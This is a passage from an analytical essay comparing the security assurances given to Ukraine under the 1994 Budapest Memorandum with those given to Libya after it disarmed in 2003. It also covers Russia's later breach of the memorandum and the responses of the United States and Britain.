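This part of the bargain dealt well with the commitment problem. Warheads and fuel moved at the same time on monthly schedules, so each side could stop if the other did, and neither stood to lose much. In May 1996 a dispute over the debt relief threatened to hold up the final warheads, but the two governments settled it, and the last trains left Ukraine on 31 May, a day early. The parties could not exchange the security assurances in instalments this way. Russia could show that it respected Ukraine's borders only by continuing to respect them after the last train had gone, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

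### The parliament's conditions

The Rada ratified START without conditions on 3 February 1994, by 260 votes to 3, but did not pass a bill to join the NPT. Leonid Kuchma, a former rocket factory director, inherited the task of getting accession approved when he beat Kravchuk in the presidential election that July. Vice President Al Gore visited Kyiv within weeks and suggested completing the deal at the CSCE summit in Budapest in December.

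On 16 November the Rada voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT, on the condition that the nuclear states first give Ukraine security guarantees by signing an "international legal document". It also declared that it would treat any threat or use of force against Ukraine by a nuclear power as grounds for leaving the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw when extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. It described Ukraine as the owner of the weapons.

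The claim of ownership nearly prevented the deal. American and British lawyers thought they could read the resolution as Ukraine joining the NPT as a non-nuclear state, but the Russian foreign ministry said the wording left Ukraine's status unclear. Nobody at the American embassy thought the Rada would vote again, so the Americans proposed that Kuchma hand over the resolution with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a state without nuclear weapons. Negotiators agreed on the note's wording in the early hours of 5 December. Later that morning Kuchma delivered both documents, and he, Clinton, Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, signed the memorandum. Britain took part because it holds the NPT's official documents, as do the United States and Russia.

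### The six paragraphs

The United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) contains the short memorandum in English, Russian and Ukrainian, all equally valid. Ukraine's commitment to eliminate its nuclear weapons appears only in the preamble. The first five paragraphs bind the United States, Russia and Britain, and the sixth binds Ukraine as well.

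In paragraph 1 the three powers commit to respecting Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders at all times, without any triggering condition. In the Trilateral Statement, Clinton and Yeltsin had referred to the borders of all CSCE members and added that states could change borders by peaceful agreement. The memorandum refers specifically to Ukraine's borders and does not mention changing them. According to Soldatenko, this was the first time Russia had recognised Ukraine's 1991 borders, including Crimea, without qualification. That mattered in Kyiv because the Russian parliament had voted unanimously in July 1993 that Sevastopol, Crimea's main port, was Russian. However, each power promised only to respect the borders itself, so the United States and Britain had not promised to make Russia respect them.

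Paragraph 2 is a negative assurance, and it too applies at all times. The three powers must not threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory or political independence, and must never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise permits. The exception is normal, but governments that attack their neighbours often claim self-defence, and the signatories named no one to judge such a claim.

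In paragraph 3 the three powers promised not to use economic coercion to make Ukraine exercise its sovereign rights in their interest. Ukraine had a practical reason to want this promise, because Russia supplied much of its gas and had sometimes reduced the flow in the early 1990s. But the promise was easy to evade because it covered only pressure applied for that purpose. Ukraine really did owe Russia money, so Russia could say it was cutting off gas over unpaid bills.

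Paragraph 4 contains the memorandum's only positive assurance. The three powers must seek immediate UN Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used". On the more natural reading, those words apply to both aggression and threats, so an invasion with tanks and conventional missiles does not trigger the paragraph. The paragraph also offers this help to Ukraine specifically as a non-nuclear member of the NPT, which suggests that the drafters had nuclear attack in mind. The words could instead be read as applying only to threats, so that a conventional invasion would be enough, but it would be odd to require a nuclear element in a threat and not in an actual attack.

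Even if Ukraine suffered a nuclear attack, paragraph 4 would require the three powers only to ask the Security Council to act. Russia is one of the Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto such action. If Russia were the attacker, it would have to seek help for Ukraine but could veto whatever the others proposed.

In paragraph 5, the three powers make the promise that Timbie had pointed to in 1992. They promise not to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the NPT unless that state, together with a nuclear-armed state, attacks them, their territories, forces or allies. For example, Ukraine would lose this protection if it attacked Russia alongside the United States, but would keep it if it attacked alone.

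In paragraph 6, all four signatories agree to consult if a situation arises that "raises a question" about the other commitments. A dispute is enough to meet this threshold. American officials added the paragraph during 1994, and Pifer says it was very important to Kyiv. It resembles the consultation clause in the earlier Ukrainian draft but omits that clause's stated aim of providing help or imposing sanctions. The signatories set no deadline for a meeting and no penalty for staying away, and they did not say what should happen if they failed to agree.

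France and China made separate statements, so Ukraine had assurances of some kind from all five permanent members of the Security Council. China's statement, dated 4 December 1994, was weaker on consultation because it called for "fair consultations" but did not require them, according to the archived encyclopedia article *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances*.

### "Assurances" and "guarantees"

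The memorandum's English title has the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles have the word for "guarantees". In all three languages, the disputed word appears only in the title, and neither term appears in any of the six paragraphs.

State Department officials chose "assurances" over "guarantees" because "guarantees" suggested the kind of commitment that the United States had made to its NATO allies. Pifer says that Russian and Ukrainian translate both English words as "guarantee", so American officials read a clarification into the negotiating record in January 1994, while the three delegations were matching the texts of the Trilateral Statement. It stated that "guarantee" in the other two languages was to be understood in the sense of the English "assurance", and the Russian and Ukrainian delegations agreed.

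Soldatenko replies that both languages have a separate word for "assurance", *zavereniya* in Russian and *zapevnennya* in Ukrainian, so the drafters could have used it. He also quotes Warren Christopher, Clinton's secretary of state, who used "guarantees" and "assurance" in the same sentence when asked whether the United States now insured Ukraine's borders. He thinks the ambiguity helped the parties compromise, because members of the Rada came to believe they were getting guarantees in a legal document, while the nuclear powers could later say it was not binding.

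The statement for the record is still strong evidence of what the negotiators understood. It concerned the Trilateral Statement, which the presidents signed eleven months before the memorandum, but the assurances in the two documents are nearly identical. However, the Rada members who voted that November were not present when it was made. Whichever word is right, the paragraphs contain no promise to fight for Ukraine.

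### What would happen after a violation

The Ukrainians asked what Washington would do if Russia broke its word. *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026), in *Newsweek*, quotes Pifer's recollection of the answer: "We're telling you now, we're not sending the 82nd Airborne". The Americans said they would do other things, but Pifer recalls that the two sides "never had a detailed conversation" about them. He explains that they were dealing with Yeltsin, who accepted Ukraine's right to exist within its 1991 borders.

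Kuchma gave *Newsweek* a similar explanation, saying he had not doubted Yeltsin's friendliness and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin. He said Ukraine had to rely "not on certainty or knowledge, but on faith in established rules". Both men judged the promise by the leader who made it, which is a mistake if the type shift problem is real. The assurances had no end date, but Yeltsin could not commit his successor to them.

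In his retrospective for CISAC, Pifer calls the missing discussion a failure of foresight on both sides. Soldatenko disagrees. He argues that the Ukrainians saw the danger but could not get better terms, because their economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow were pressing them. Talbott had said in 1992 that no state on earth had more need than Ukraine of security guarantees against Russia, and the Ukrainians hardened their position when the Russian parliament claimed Sevastopol during the negotiations.

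The two explanations are closer than they look. Pifer himself says that if Ukraine had demanded firmer guarantees, the United States and Britain would have refused and the talks would have stalled. Still, Washington could have discussed sanctions or arms supplies in advance without promising troops. The negotiators had worked out warhead shipments month by month, so they were capable of planning in that kind of detail.

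### Political pledge or binding treaty

Belarus was the first to test the memorandum's legal status. Belarus and Kazakhstan had received almost identical memoranda on the same day as Ukraine. In 2007 the Belarusian ambassador in Washington complained that American sanctions broke his country's memorandum. An American official replied that the sanctions were consistent with "our political commitments and our obligations", according to *David Kramer* (2007), an article on the Belarusian news site Charter 97.

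Belarus then registered its memorandum with the UN on 3 September 2012 (United Nations, *Memorandum of Security Assurances in connection with the Republic of Belarus Accession*, 1994). That December, its delegation complained to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the CSCE's successor, that the sanctions grossly violated the promise not to use economic coercion (OSCE, 2012). In January 2013, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States had taken on "legally binding obligations", according to Charter 97's *MFA attacks the USA because of sanctions*.

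In April 2013 the American government replied that its sanctions were aimed at human rights abuses and other illicit activities by the Belarusian government, and added that the memorandum was "not legally binding". The human rights argument might have been enough, since pressure over human rights is hard to describe as seeking an advantage for the United States. Any signatory of one of these documents could argue that it was not legally binding, and Russia did so against Ukraine from 2014. A Russian spokeswoman quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* called Ukraine's memorandum a "package of political agreements" and "not an international treaty".

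The best evidence for the political reading is what the Americans intended and what they told Ukraine. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty that would need the Senate's consent, and State Department lawyers checked the wording with this in mind. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that the American ambassador told the Ukrainian foreign ministry in discussions of a 1992 draft that there would be no binding guarantees. British officials reportedly said much the same. The English text fits this account, since the three powers reaffirm an "obligation" in paragraph 2, which repeats the UN Charter, but only a "commitment" in paragraphs 1, 3, 4 and 5. Robert Lawless, a law professor at West Point, goes further and argues that the memorandum is a set of one-sided commitments, not an agreement.

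Soldatenko argues that the memorandum is a binding treaty, starting with the Russian and Ukrainian texts. Each uses a single word throughout where the English distinguishes "obligation" from "commitment". The Ukrainian text also uses "enters into force" on signature, which is treaty language, where the English has "become applicable". The Russian is closer to the English here, which weakens the point a little. He answers Lawless by citing paragraph 6, in which all four states take on the same duty to consult.

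He also relies on *Qatar v. Bahrain*, which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, decided five months before the signing in Budapest. The court held that the minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement because they listed commitments, whatever the ministers who signed them had intended. He argues that the American, British and Russian lawyers should have known of this ruling and could have added a sentence saying that the memorandum was not binding. They did not, and the Rada had made a legal document its condition for joining the NPT. Other rulings support the opposite conclusion. The tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration gave little legal weight to statements that merely reaffirmed existing commitments, and the word "reaffirm" appears in each of the memorandum's first five paragraphs.

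Ukraine had published the memorandum among its treaties in the 1990s, but registered it with the UN only on 2 October 2014, after Russia had taken Crimea. Registration does not turn a political document into a treaty. Soldatenko gives more weight to the lack of public objection from the United States or Britain, and to a joint statement with Ukraine that year in which both had called the memorandum an agreement setting out the signatories' "obligations". This is hard to reconcile with what the United States had told Belarus a year earlier.

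The evidence of what the parties intended favors reading the memorandum as a political commitment, because the Americans told the Ukrainians plainly that they would not sign a legally binding treaty. The memorandum's wording is much less clear. Soldatenko claims only that it was deliberately ambiguous and that the arguments for treating the memorandum as a binding treaty are plausible.

Whether the memorandum is a treaty matters less to Ukraine's safety than the long dispute over it suggests. Russia already had a binding duty under the UN Charter not to attack, as a speaker points out in *Closing Plenary*, the record of a discussion among international lawyers. Russia confirmed Ukraine's borders again in a friendship treaty that both countries had ratified by 1998, according to Euromaidan Press (2014), a Ukrainian news site. Even if the memorandum is a treaty, the United States and Britain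 had no duty to defend Ukraine, because none of its six paragraphs contains one. Its status matters most for paragraph 6, because the duty to consult was the main promise in it that the signatories had not already made elsewhere.

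## What Libya was promised and what it received

Libya had no signed security assurance when it announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes, whereas Ukraine had one, however weak, before it finished disarming. Libya got one in 2006, from Britain alone, after nearly everything of value in the programmes had left the country.

### Earlier attempts at a deal

Libya first tried to open talks with the United States in early 1992, through William Rogers, a former American official, and Gary Hart, a former senator. Libya seemed flexible about its weapons, but both men found little interest in Washington, according to Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya?*, a study of American policy from 1981 to 2003. The United States had spent much of the 1980s trying to bring Qaddafi down. It also held Libya responsible for the December 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie,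 Scotland, which killed 270 people. In the spring of 1992, the UN imposed sanctions on Libya over the bombing.

In August 1998 the United States and Britain separated the Lockerbie dispute from the one over Libya's weapons. The UN would suspend its sanctions if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial in the Netherlands, while American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Qaddafi feared that the trial was a step towards overthrowing him. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, assured him in writing that nobody would use the suspects to undermine his regime, and Qaddafi handed them over in April 1999.

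Secret talks between the three governments began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted and partly because intelligence reports showed no urgent threat. They suspended the talks in 2000, fearing a leak during the presidential election, and resumed them in October 2001. At around the same time, Libya paid Khan for its 10,000-centrifuge plant, so Qaddafi was buying equipment for a bomb while exploring a deal.

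### The talks of 2003

In March 2003 Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, head of Libya's external intelligence, told British intelligence (MI6) that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. They asked the British to bring in the Americans. An MI6 officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, as the invasion of Iraq began. Within days, President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, agreed to find out whether Libya was serious. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) gives one of the fullest accounts of what followed. Tobey served on Bush's National Security Council staff and interviewed nine former American, British and IAEA officials.

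Bush gave the job to Stephen Kappes, a senior CIA officer, who worked with Mark Allen of MI6. At the first meeting, in mid-April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested Libya would eliminate its secret programmes but wanted a "sign of good faith" first. Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing until it could verify what Libya had done. The Libyans also asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees, according to a journalist's account that Pauly quotes in *They Will Laugh at Us*. The Americans and British told them to give up the weapons before expecting any guarantee.

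Two more meetings, in May and August, achieved little. In early September Qaddafi received Kappes and Allen in an office that American bombers had hit in 1986. He raged against the West for nearly fifteen minutes, then said he wanted to "clean the file", but he still denied having the weapons. He refused inspections but thought "visits" by experts might be possible.

The centrifuge parts seized from the *BBC China* on 3 October gave the Americans and British proof. John Bolton, the State Department's head of arms control, did not know about the talks and planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but George Tenet, the director of the CIA, stopped him. On 7 October Allen showed the Libyans the evidence in private. They replied that people unaware of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks started, but they agreed to let in a team of experts.

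The experts stayed from 19 to 29 October. Their hosts told them more about missiles and chemical weapons but said the nuclear work was only for electricity. Some of the Libyans seemed to suspect that Qaddafi was testing their loyalty. When the experts packed their bags and threatened to leave, the Libyans disclosed a little more. During the visit Qaddafi asked Kappes whether the United States would really keep its side of the bargain, and Kappes told him that Bush was a man of his word.

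On 20 November, at a hotel in the English Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a recording from February 2002 of Khan and Matuq, the head of the nuclear programme, discussing the centrifuge plant. According to a Libyan transcript that journalists found after Qaddafi's fall, Kappes said that in other circumstances Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have talked about it at the UN. He then passed on a message from Bush expressing a "personal desire for friendship". During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted trying to build nuclear weapons and acknowledged 25 tons of mustard agent.

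The two sides still had to agree on what Libya would say in public. When they met in London on 16 December, the Libyans brought a three-paragraph draft that mentioned no weapons programme, and wanted to discuss sanctions first. Robert Joseph, from Bush's staff, refused. After six hours the Libyans accepted specific statements about each type of weapon.

American troops in Iraq had captured Saddam Hussein three days before that meeting. Pauly writes that this made Qaddafi hesitate, and that Libya suggested delaying the announcement and asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. When Blair telephoned on 18 December, Qaddafi said he did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington, and he feared an attack if he admitted to having the weapons. Blair told him that if he was clear about the programmes and about eliminating them, Britain and the United States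 would respond positively.

Libya sent two more drafts that day. Bush and Blair's officials rejected both, and the three governments settled the text on 19 December. The foreign minister announced that Libya had acted "with its own free will", and Qaddafi endorsed the announcement in one written sentence. Bush replied that leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations".

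### What the promises covered

By then Libya had received friendly messages from Bush and Blair, Blair's word by telephone, and two public statements of welcome. William Burns, who led the American side from 2001, had also told Libya's negotiators that Washington had no interest in regime change. None of this was a pledge about Libya's future safety. Burns was describing American policy at the time, and no one said how long that policy would last.

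Braut-Hegghammer reports in her Wilson Center article that Libya sought a security guarantee and did not get one. American and British negotiators did suggest that they would sell Libya military equipment, but she says it remains unclear exactly what they promised or how each side understood it. Saif al-Islam told her that one of his father's hardest worries was that Western powers might support a popular uprising against him once Libya had disarmed. The published accounts of the talks do not mention any promise about that.

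### Fear, sanctions or assurance

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, said that Libya disarmed because it was afraid after the invasion of Iraq. In the 2004 election campaign, Cheney pointed out that the announcement came five days after American troops captured Saddam. There is other evidence that Libya was afraid. Its foreign minister recalled that in 2001 Bush warned Qaddafi, through Algeria's president, that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Qaddafi did not get rid of them. Kappes also thought that the speed of the American victory in Afghanistan had impressed the Libyans.

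However, Libya had raised the subject of disarmament in 1992 and again in 1999, and it had revealed most of its nuclear programme before Saddam Hussein's capture. It also kept importing centrifuge parts for months after the invasion of Iraq. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force mattered but was probably not the most important factor.

They put more weight on Libya's economy and on diplomacy. Carnegie Endowment (2004) likewise credits decades of sanctions with bringing Libya into negotiations. Libya's economy shrank by 30% in 1993, and inflation reached 50% the next year. Qaddafi survived an attempted coup in 1993 and faced an Islamist insurgency later in the decade. His government split between officials who wanted foreign investment and others who wanted to keep defying the West, and in 1998 he sided with the first group.

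By 2003 the UN sanctions were no longer in force and Libya's oil income had recovered, from under $6 billion in 1998 to nearly $12 billion a year. American sanctions still hurt because American companies had built much of the oil industry. In 1999 the head of the national oil company said that his staff were searching junkyards for parts to recondition. Sanctions explain well why Libya wanted a deal, but they do not explain why it agreed in December 2003, since they had been in place for years.

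To explain the timing, Pauly rates how believable the threats against Libya and the assurances to it were at seven points. The ratings below are slightly simplified.

| Date | Credibility of threats | Severity of threats | Credibility of assurance | Nuclear concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Low | Low | Not rated | No |
| 1986 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1998 | High | Medium | Low | No |
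| 2001 | Higher | High | Low | No |
| March 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003 | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

Credible threats were not enough to make Libya give way, or it would have done so in 1986, or by 2001 at the latest. Pauly blames its refusals in 1986 and 1995 mainly on the American aim of removing Qaddafi, since no promise can make a government accept its own removal. From 1998 the United States was willing to leave him in power but had not yet convinced him of that. Between March and December 2003 the ratings for threats stay the same and only the rating for assurance rises. Pauly attributes the rise to Washington and London having dealt with Lockerbie separately, kept Bolton and the Israelis out of the talks, and shown Libya what they already knew. He recommends these remedies for any such bargain.

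The ratings behind this pattern are Pauly's own judgements, and the disclosures may have worked mainly as pressure. After the seizure and the recording that autumn, Libya could no longer hope to build a bomb in secret, so its programme was worth less. Tenet wanted the seizure to give the Libyans a greater incentive to disarm, and Tobey thinks the intelligence probably convinced them that they could not have succeeded anyway.

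Pauly's best reply is how the Americans and British handled the seizure. Saif al-Islam later said their discretion had reassured his father that they were not looking for an excuse to attack. Saif had reason to present the deal as an agreement between friends, but his explanation is plausible, because a government looking for a pretext would have held Bolton's press conference. Qaddafi's hesitation in the days after Saddam's capture also supports Pauly, since the threat to him personally had just grown, yet he held back until Blair called. This was only one short delay, though, and his first complaint to Blair was about looking weak. Pauly acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how Tripoli received these signals than of how Washington and London sent them.

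His argument has a different problem if Libya's 1999 offer was sincere, because part of the delay then came from the Americans' decision to settle Lockerbie first, not from Libyan distrust. But Libya's later purchase from Khan suggests that it had at least not committed to disarming.

These explanations are compatible. In the earlier inequality, sanctions, fear and exposure lowered *K*, the value of keeping the programme, while assurance lowered *p*, the chance of betrayal. Sanctions seem to have done most to make Libya want a bargain, and exposure and assurance together best explain why it agreed to one in December 2003. Fear after the invasion of Iraq probably helped, but much less than Bush and Cheney claimed.

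Pauly rates assurance as high, even though Libya had asked for a guarantee and been refused. His rating concerns whether Libya could expect the United States and Britain to punish it as soon as it confessed. By December it had fair grounds to think they would not. They had already passed up one pretext, and Bush and Blair wanted a success to show Iran and North Korea. Attacking Libya after it disarmed would have ruined that.

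Bush and Blair's wish for a success story could protect Qaddafi for a few years, but a guarantee would have had to hold for much longer. Their successors might not share that wish, which is the type shift problem again. Qaddafi had asked for protection against later betrayal, but he settled for good evidence that Bush and Blair would not betray him immediately.

### The order of disarmament and rewards

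Libya disarmed much faster than it was rewarded. In January 2004, the first American aircraft took away the uranium hexafluoride, missile guidance sets and crucial centrifuge parts. In March, a ship removed the bulkier equipment, including the uranium-conversion plant and the Scud C missiles. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* reports that the United States also removed more than 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

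| Date | What Libya did | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Handed over the Lockerbie suspects | UN suspended its sanctions |
| August–September 2003 | Agreed to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion | UN lifted its sanctions; American ones stayed |
| December 2003 | Announced that it would disarm | Public welcome from Bush and Blair |
| January 2004 | Gave up the most sensitive nuclear items; joined the Chemical Weapons Convention | |
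| February 2004 | | US ended its travel ban and reopened a small diplomatic office |
| March 2004 | Gave up the remaining nuclear equipment and Scud Cs; accepted wider IAEA inspections | |
| April 2004 | | US began easing its sanctions |
| June 2004 | | US upgraded its office in Tripoli |
| September 2004 | | US lifted most remaining sanctions |
| May 2006 | | US restored full diplomatic relations |
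| June 2006 | | US took Libya off its terrorism list; Britain signed the joint letter |
| October 2007 | | UN members elected Libya to the Security Council |

Pauly gives April 2005 as the date when Bush lifted most sanctions, but Jentleson and Whytock cite White House announcements from April and September 2004. The latter two describe the pace of rewards as consistent and balanced. That is fair for the Lockerbie dispute, where Libya took one step and received one reward, but less so for the weapons. By the end of March 2004 Libya had given up almost everything that mattered and had received only a travel concession and a small diplomatic office, so it had little left to withhold if the Americans slowed down. Ukraine, by contrast, had exchanged warheads for reactor fuel on monthly schedules.

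Libya probably waited so long to be removed from the terrorism list mainly because the weapons deal did not settle every American complaint. *They Will Laugh at Us* quotes Tobey's recollection that the sanctions over weapons, terrorism and human rights were "all interwoven", so officials had to work out which ones they could lift. In June 2004 American officials also disclosed evidence that Libya had plotted in 2003 to assassinate Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia, which probably added to the delay.

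Libya did not fully keep its side of the bargain. It destroyed more than 3,000 empty chemical munitions in 2004, but after Qaddafi's fall the new government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which Qaddafi had never declared. Almost a decade after the deal, Libya had destroyed only about half of its declared chemical stocks. Tobey blames the delay partly on wavering American and international attention.

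### The British letter of 2006

On 26 June 2006 Kim Howells, a junior British minister, and Libya's secretary for European affairs signed a "Joint Letter on Peace and Security" in Tripoli. Britain's ambassador, Jones Parry, sent it to the UN Security Council two days later. *Carta de fecha 28 de junio de 2006 dirigida a la Presidenta* (2006), the UN's Spanish translation of his covering note, includes all nine paragraphs of the letter.

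Under the letter's negative assurance, neither state may threaten or use force against the other's territory or political independence. Both must try to settle disputes quickly through direct talks, and must respect the principle of not interfering in each other's internal affairs. They also recall a commitment not to organise, assist or take part in acts of civil strife or terrorism. No other written promise came closer to addressing Qaddafi's fear of a Western-backed uprising. But another paragraph confirms both states' duty to support human rights, and Britain could cite that duty against a government that was killing protesters.

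Britain's positive assurance was narrower. If someone attacked or threatened Libya with chemical or biological weapons, Britain would ask the Security Council to act and would support Libya in line with the Council's decisions. For nuclear attacks, Britain repeated in the letter an assurance it had given every non-nuclear member of the NPT in 1995. As in Ukraine's memorandum, an invasion with only conventional weapons would not trigger any of these promises.

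Britain also promised to work to strengthen Libya's defences against all threats, directly or through other countries, and offered equipment and experts to convert the abandoned programmes to peaceful uses. The Budapest Memorandum contains nothing like either promise. The defence promise could have been valuable, since it might have led to arms and training, but the letter does not specify how much help Britain would give or when.

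Howells hoped that the letter would show other states the advantages of Libya's decision. Libya seems to have valued it too, since it sent the text to the IAEA, which published it as *Lettre commune sur la paix et la sécurité*. The United States, however, had no plans for a similar agreement. Nguyen reported in *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances* that an American official said that August it was too early to consider one. The United States, the government best able to harm Qaddafi, had therefore still given Libya no written security assurance.

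### Libyan complaints before 2011

Libyan officials were unhappy with the bargain long before the uprising. Ludovica Castelli writes for the Stimson Center that by late 2004 they were frustrated that they had received neither the security assurances nor the weapons they expected, and that American sanctions were ending slowly. Libya had also wanted help with peaceful nuclear power, but its old reputation still counted against it.

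Braut-Hegghammer heard similar complaints in Libya in 2005 and 2006. Many of the officials she interviewed felt cheated and humiliated, and some had come to regret the decision to disarm. They had expected the end of sanctions to revive the whole economy, but it had not. They complained that other governments still treated them as second-class members of international bodies. They also resented the claim that Libya had disarmed for fear of sharing Saddam's fate, because Libya had started talking to the Americans and British before the invasion of Iraq.

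Some of this disappointment was about things nobody had clearly promised. Lifting sanctions allows foreign companies to invest but does not make them do so, and Bush had offered better relations without saying how good they would be. The complaints about arms and security are harder to dismiss, because Libya had asked for a guarantee and its negotiators had heard hints of arms sales. The British letter partly addressed both complaints, but it came two and a half years after Libya had agreed to disarm.

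## Russia's breach and the response of the other signatories

Russia first tested the Budapest Memorandum with gas cutoffs and customs checks, years before it sent soldiers. In January 2006 Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, cut off Ukraine for three days after Kyiv refused to pay more than four times the old price. It did so again in January 2009, for almost three weeks. Both cuts looked political because the Orange Revolution of 2004 had brought to power a president who wanted Ukraine to join NATO. But Ukraine had been paying much less than Gazprom's customers further west, and in 2009 the two sides were in a real dispute over debts. Russia could therefore say it was only collecting what it was owed, and that paragraph 3 of the memorandum, on economic coercion, did not apply.

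That excuse did not apply in 2013, when Ukraine was preparing to sign an association agreement with the European Union. In August, Russian customs officers held up almost all Ukrainian goods at the border for about a week. Sergei Glazyev, an adviser to Putin, said that Russia would tighten its checks if Ukraine took the "suicidal step" of signing. Signing a trade agreement is plainly a sovereign right, and holding up goods to prevent it is the kind of coercion paragraph 3 forbids. In November President Viktor Yanukovych suspended the signing, and the next month Putin offered him $15 billion in loans and cheaper gas. The United States and Britain did not penalise Russia for any of this.

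### Crimea, Paris and the Security Council

Yanukovych's decision set off mass protests in Kyiv, and he fled in February 2014 after police had killed dozens of demonstrators. On 27 February armed men in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea's parliament. Russia organised a referendum there on 16 March and annexed the peninsula two days later. Putin at first denied that the men were Russian soldiers, then acknowledged in April that Russian troops had taken part. Cruise (2026) points out in *The Budapest Memorandum* that the seizure broke the memorandum's first two paragraphs, which cover borders and the use of force.

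Ukraine asked for consultations under paragraph 6. On 5 March the American secretary of state, John Kerry, and the British foreign secretary, William Hague, met Ukraine's acting foreign minister, Andrii Deshchytsia, in Paris. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris for a conference on Lebanon and talked to Kerry separately that day, but declined to join the meeting. The three ministers called for international observers in Crimea and direct talks between Kyiv and Moscow. Lavrov's refusal broke the promise to consult, the only one in the memorandum that was mostly new. Russia faced no penalty because the signatories had not set one.

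On 15 March, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution declaring the coming referendum invalid. China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia could use the same veto to block the Council's help under paragraph 4, which applies only where nuclear weapons are involved and so was not tested here. The UN General Assembly, where there is no veto, backed Ukraine's borders by 100 votes to 11. Its resolutions are not binding, and in April armed groups backed by Russia began seizing towns in the Donbas.

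At the Munich Security Conference on 19 February 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014 to convene the memorandum's signatories, without success. He announced a fourth attempt. If it failed, he said, Ukraine would have every right to think that the memorandum did not work and that the whole package of decisions made in 1994 was in doubt. Russia invaded five days later. The next day it vetoed another Security Council resolution, which eleven members supported.

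Russia has kept only one of the promises it made in 1994, the one in paragraph 5 not to use nuclear weapons. Putin and his officials have repeatedly hinted at nuclear use since 2022. Paragraph 5 forbids only use, but paragraph 2 forbids threats of force of any kind.

### Russia's justifications

Putin gave his first justification on 4 March 2014. He called the change of government in Kyiv an unconstitutional coup, and said that if it was a revolution, a new state had emerged with which Russia had signed nothing. His complaint about procedure has some merit, because the Ukrainian parliament removed Yanukovych by 328 votes to none, while the constitution required at least 338 votes and a review by the courts.

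A coup in Kyiv in 2014 would not by itself have freed Russia from its promise. The memorandum's assurances are to Ukraine, with no condition about who governs it. A state's commitments normally survive even an irregular change of government, because otherwise no state could rely on an agreement with a neighbour that might have a revolution. If Ukraine really had become a new state in 2014, it would also have been freed from its own promise to stay non-nuclear, a conclusion Russia has never accepted. Russia went on to deal with the president Ukrainians elected that May but still kept Crimea, and it invaded in 2022, when his elected successor was in office.

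That spring the Russian foreign ministry added that Russia had never promised to keep any part of Ukraine's population in the country against its will. By this account, Crimea left because of Ukraine's internal troubles. But Russia had promised in paragraph 1 to respect Ukraine's existing borders, and it moved one of them. A promise not to use force would also mean little if the attacker could hold a vote under occupation and call the result a local decision.

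In January 2016 Lavrov made a simpler argument, that the memorandum contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, and that Russia had kept it. His description fits only paragraph 5 and leaves out the other promises, four of which do not mention nuclear weapons. In October 2025 he again said that Russia was complying with the memorandum and accused Ukraine of breaking it, according to *РФ дотримується Будапештського меморандуму* (Lytvyn, 2025), a report by a Ukrainian news channel.

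The remaining justification is the expansion of NATO, whose members declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join. The memorandum does not mention alliances or commit Ukraine to neutrality. Ukraine was nevertheless neutral when Russia took Crimea, under a 2010 law that ruled out joining any military bloc. Parliament ended that policy only in December 2014, after the annexation. Mearsheimer, who had urged Ukraine to keep its weapons in 1993, later blamed NATO's expansion for the war. He may be at least partly right about Russia's motives, but they did not release Russia from its commitments under the memorandum.

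Paragraph 2 makes an exception for self-defence, which Putin claimed on the morning of the invasion. He said Russia was acting under Article 51 of the UN Charter, partly on behalf of two "republics" in the Donbas that it had recognised three days before. Article 51 allows force in response to an armed attack, but Ukraine had not attacked Russia, and hardly any government apart from Russia's regarded the republics as states that could ask for help. The memorandum's signatories had named nobody to judge such a claim, so Ukraine took a related dispute to the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention. In March 2022 the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia ignored the order.

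### Whether the United States and Britain broke their word

The United States and Britain kept their promises as written. They did not attack Ukraine, and they took part in consultations when it asked for them. They also went to the Security Council over Russia's conventional attacks, although paragraph 4 did not require them to.

Many Ukrainians, and some Americans, think this is too low a standard. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum, said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up its weapons. On the anniversary in December 2026, he wrote that the Ukrainians had kept their word and "have every right to expect the rest of us to keep ours", as NV's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026) reports. He did not say which promise the United States had yet to keep, but he probably meant the expectation that American officials created in 1994 by telling the Ukrainians that the United States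 would act, short of sending troops, if Russia attacked.

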